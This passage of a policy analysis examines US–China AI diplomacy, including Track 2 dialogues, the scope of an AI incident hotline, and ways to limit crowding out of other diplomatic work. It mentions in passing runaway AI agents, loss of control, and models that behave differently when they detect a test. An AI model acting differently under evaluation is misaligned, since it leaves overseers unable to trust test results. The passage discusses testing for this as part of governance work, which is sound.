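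Separate expert talks can last. By January 2025, the Track 2 dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua had held 11 rounds in just over five years, under two US administrations, according to Brookings (2025). The participants met in third countries, or online during the COVID-19 pandemic, and wrote a shared glossary of AI terms. But unofficial talks last partly because they don't commit anyone to anything.

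Of the four designs, separate talks with shared staff seem best suited to the present situation. They keep the agreements independent, but work on AI could still help with nuclear or biological risk. A formal package makes sense mainly when a valuable agreement has little chance on its own and both leaders are willing to spend time on it.

### Why the current talks leave little to trade

Lonergan argues that the US–China AI talks are best understood as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. The dialogue and the incident channel wouldn't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and neither includes enforcement or verification.

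If Lonergan is right, tying AI talks to talks on other risks would be a poor approach. Both governments gain from a prompt warning about a runaway AI agent, so neither should have to make a nuclear concession to get one. Elmgren and Koh worry that China might demand concessions anyway, as it has for earlier communication channels. They think the best protection is if both governments see the risks as roughly equal, since neither could then gain much by threatening to stay away.

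Speakers were similarly cautious at Brookings' *How China and the US will regulate AI models for safety* (2026), an online discussion on 6 October. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing", in which the two countries would first share limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and then negotiate what each had to disclose. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested comparing how they test for loss of control and evaluate models that behave differently when they detect a test. Neither country would have to accept a binding limit first.

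James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said arms control did not suit AI at this stage because the United States and China perceive the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He preferred talks on standards, principles and guidelines.

Chan also wanted the dialogue to remain official, because Chinese participants need approval from top leaders. This makes it hard to keep technical talks out of politics, since those leaders can also stop the talks.

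### Can technical talks escape political disputes?

Several Chinese experts want narrow technical cooperation but doubt it can survive regardless of the political climate. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the main obstacles are "less technical than political". American and Chinese experts already discuss loss of control, cyberattacks and biological misuse in unofficial talks, as Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* also notes. Xiao thinks official progress needs a minimum of mutual confidence, and she advises against new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. She also criticises Beijing for not saying publicly what it wants from the dialogue.

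According to the newsletter on Chinese experts' views, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University calls for talks with a "bounded scope", though her list of suitable subjects is long, running from fraud to AI in nuclear command. She adds that China wouldn't accept a passive role under safety rules that the United States had written alone.

The Chinese government links the AI talks to its wider relationship with the United States. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman described the talks as part of building a relationship of "strategic stability". This makes it unlikely that the talks can be fully insulated from the rest of the relationship, because a government that uses them to signal good relations may also suspend them to signal displeasure.

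Washington ignored Xiao's advice when it tightened chip controls just before the Shenzhen summit, but the summit went ahead. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said afterwards that competition over AI wouldn't affect the understanding on military decisions. This is mildly encouraging, but Xi had many other reasons to go ahead with a summit in his own country. A better test would be whether lower-level AI officials kept meeting after a serious quarrel.

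### Could the AI incident channel carry other warnings?

The existing US–China hotlines have a poor record. A call on the defence ministries' telephone link needs 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh. Beijing didn't answer American calls on the leaders' hotline after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after American and Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. If an AI hotline worked better, the two governments would therefore be tempted to use it for other matters too.

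Some biological warnings would fit easily into Elmgren and Koh's design, which covers misuse by non-state groups. That would include a terrorist using a model to help make a pathogen. The Express Tribune reports that Bessent has said later talks could cover this danger. Natural outbreaks would fit less easily, because health officials would need to exchange case reports and samples for weeks or months.

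Nuclear warnings are harder to include. If an AI system misread a radar signal, the officer who took the call would need to find out at once whether any missiles were in the air. Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the AI line because military contacts are especially likely to stop in a dispute. Godek and Elmgren would instead adapt the existing defence lines for military AI.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center offers a precedent for adding a subject to an existing communication line instead of building a new system. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to use it for warnings about cyber incidents as well as arms control notices. In 2016, the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow about interference in the US election, so a line intended for technical notices carried an accusation. Elmgren and Koh would keep accusations of deliberate attacks off the AI channel for this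 reason.

Covering more subjects could also slow the line down, since each would bring in another agency to consult. It would create more reasons to close the line as well. If each subject had an independent 10% chance in a given year of causing a quarrel that shut the line, the chance of it staying open that year would be 90% with one subject and about 73% with three.

The best argument for giving the line a wider purpose is that its staff would get more practice. Elmgren and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges so that staff are ready for a crisis, and covering more subjects would give them more to exchange. A simpler solution is to give the duty officers up-to-date contacts for their nuclear and health counterparts and hold a joint drill once a year. The line would keep its narrow purpose, and its staff could still redirect an urgent call.

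The two governments could widen the channel once it had worked for a few years. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* points out that cooperation on civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance began with narrow, practical measures and grew. That growth can be slow, as when the superpowers extended their naval safety rules to other forces.

### What would reduce crowding out?

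How governments organise AI talks also affects how much time the talks take from other work. There is little direct evidence on how to keep AI diplomacy from crowding out other work, so the case for each remedy rests mostly on experience in other fields. The cost estimates are only illustrative.

Holding meetings together is the easiest way to save delegates' time. In about six weeks of 2026, AI featured at the G7 summit, the UN Global Dialogue and two other UN-linked conferences, while China prepared for its own, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). If a two-day meeting normally needs two days of travel, attending it as part of an existing trip adds two days away instead of four. The Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions on hazardous chemicals and waste share a secretariat and have held their conferences back to back since 2013.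 This reduces travel but not preparation, and a one-person delegation can end up worse off if sessions run in parallel.

Hiring new staff for AI protects other work more directly, provided the money is new. The evidence for this is mostly arithmetic. If a negotiator costs $250,000 a year with travel and support, two cost $500,000. New negotiators also need years to become useful. Borrowing experts is quicker but can hurt nuclear work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* lists the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons among the many US bodies that could contribute to work on advanced AI.

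Small delegations need staff as well as travel money. The UN climate talks have a voluntary fund that pays for delegates from poorer countries to attend, and a similar fund for AI could bring 50 delegates to a meeting for about $300,000, at $6,000 each. The Commonwealth's office for small states in Geneva partly addresses the staff shortage by providing cheap office space and shared advisers on trade and human rights. Five shared advisers on AI, at $200,000 each, would cost $1 million a year, less than 0.1% of what the main AI safety donors expect to give in 2026. Governments would want to know who was paying, since some of those donors have money in AI companies.

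End dates would stop governments from continuing new forums out of habit. They are very easy to adopt, and international bodies often outlive their usefulness. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, the political scientist Julia Gray (2018) classified 38% of the international economic organisations she studied as "zombies", which still operate but make little progress towards their goals. However, renewing a forum takes negotiating time, and an end date gives opponents an easy way to end something useful. New START had an end date, and nothing has replaced it. A five-year limit would suit a series of summits that mainly produces declarations, but it would be a mistake for a hotline, which may go unused for years before it is needed.
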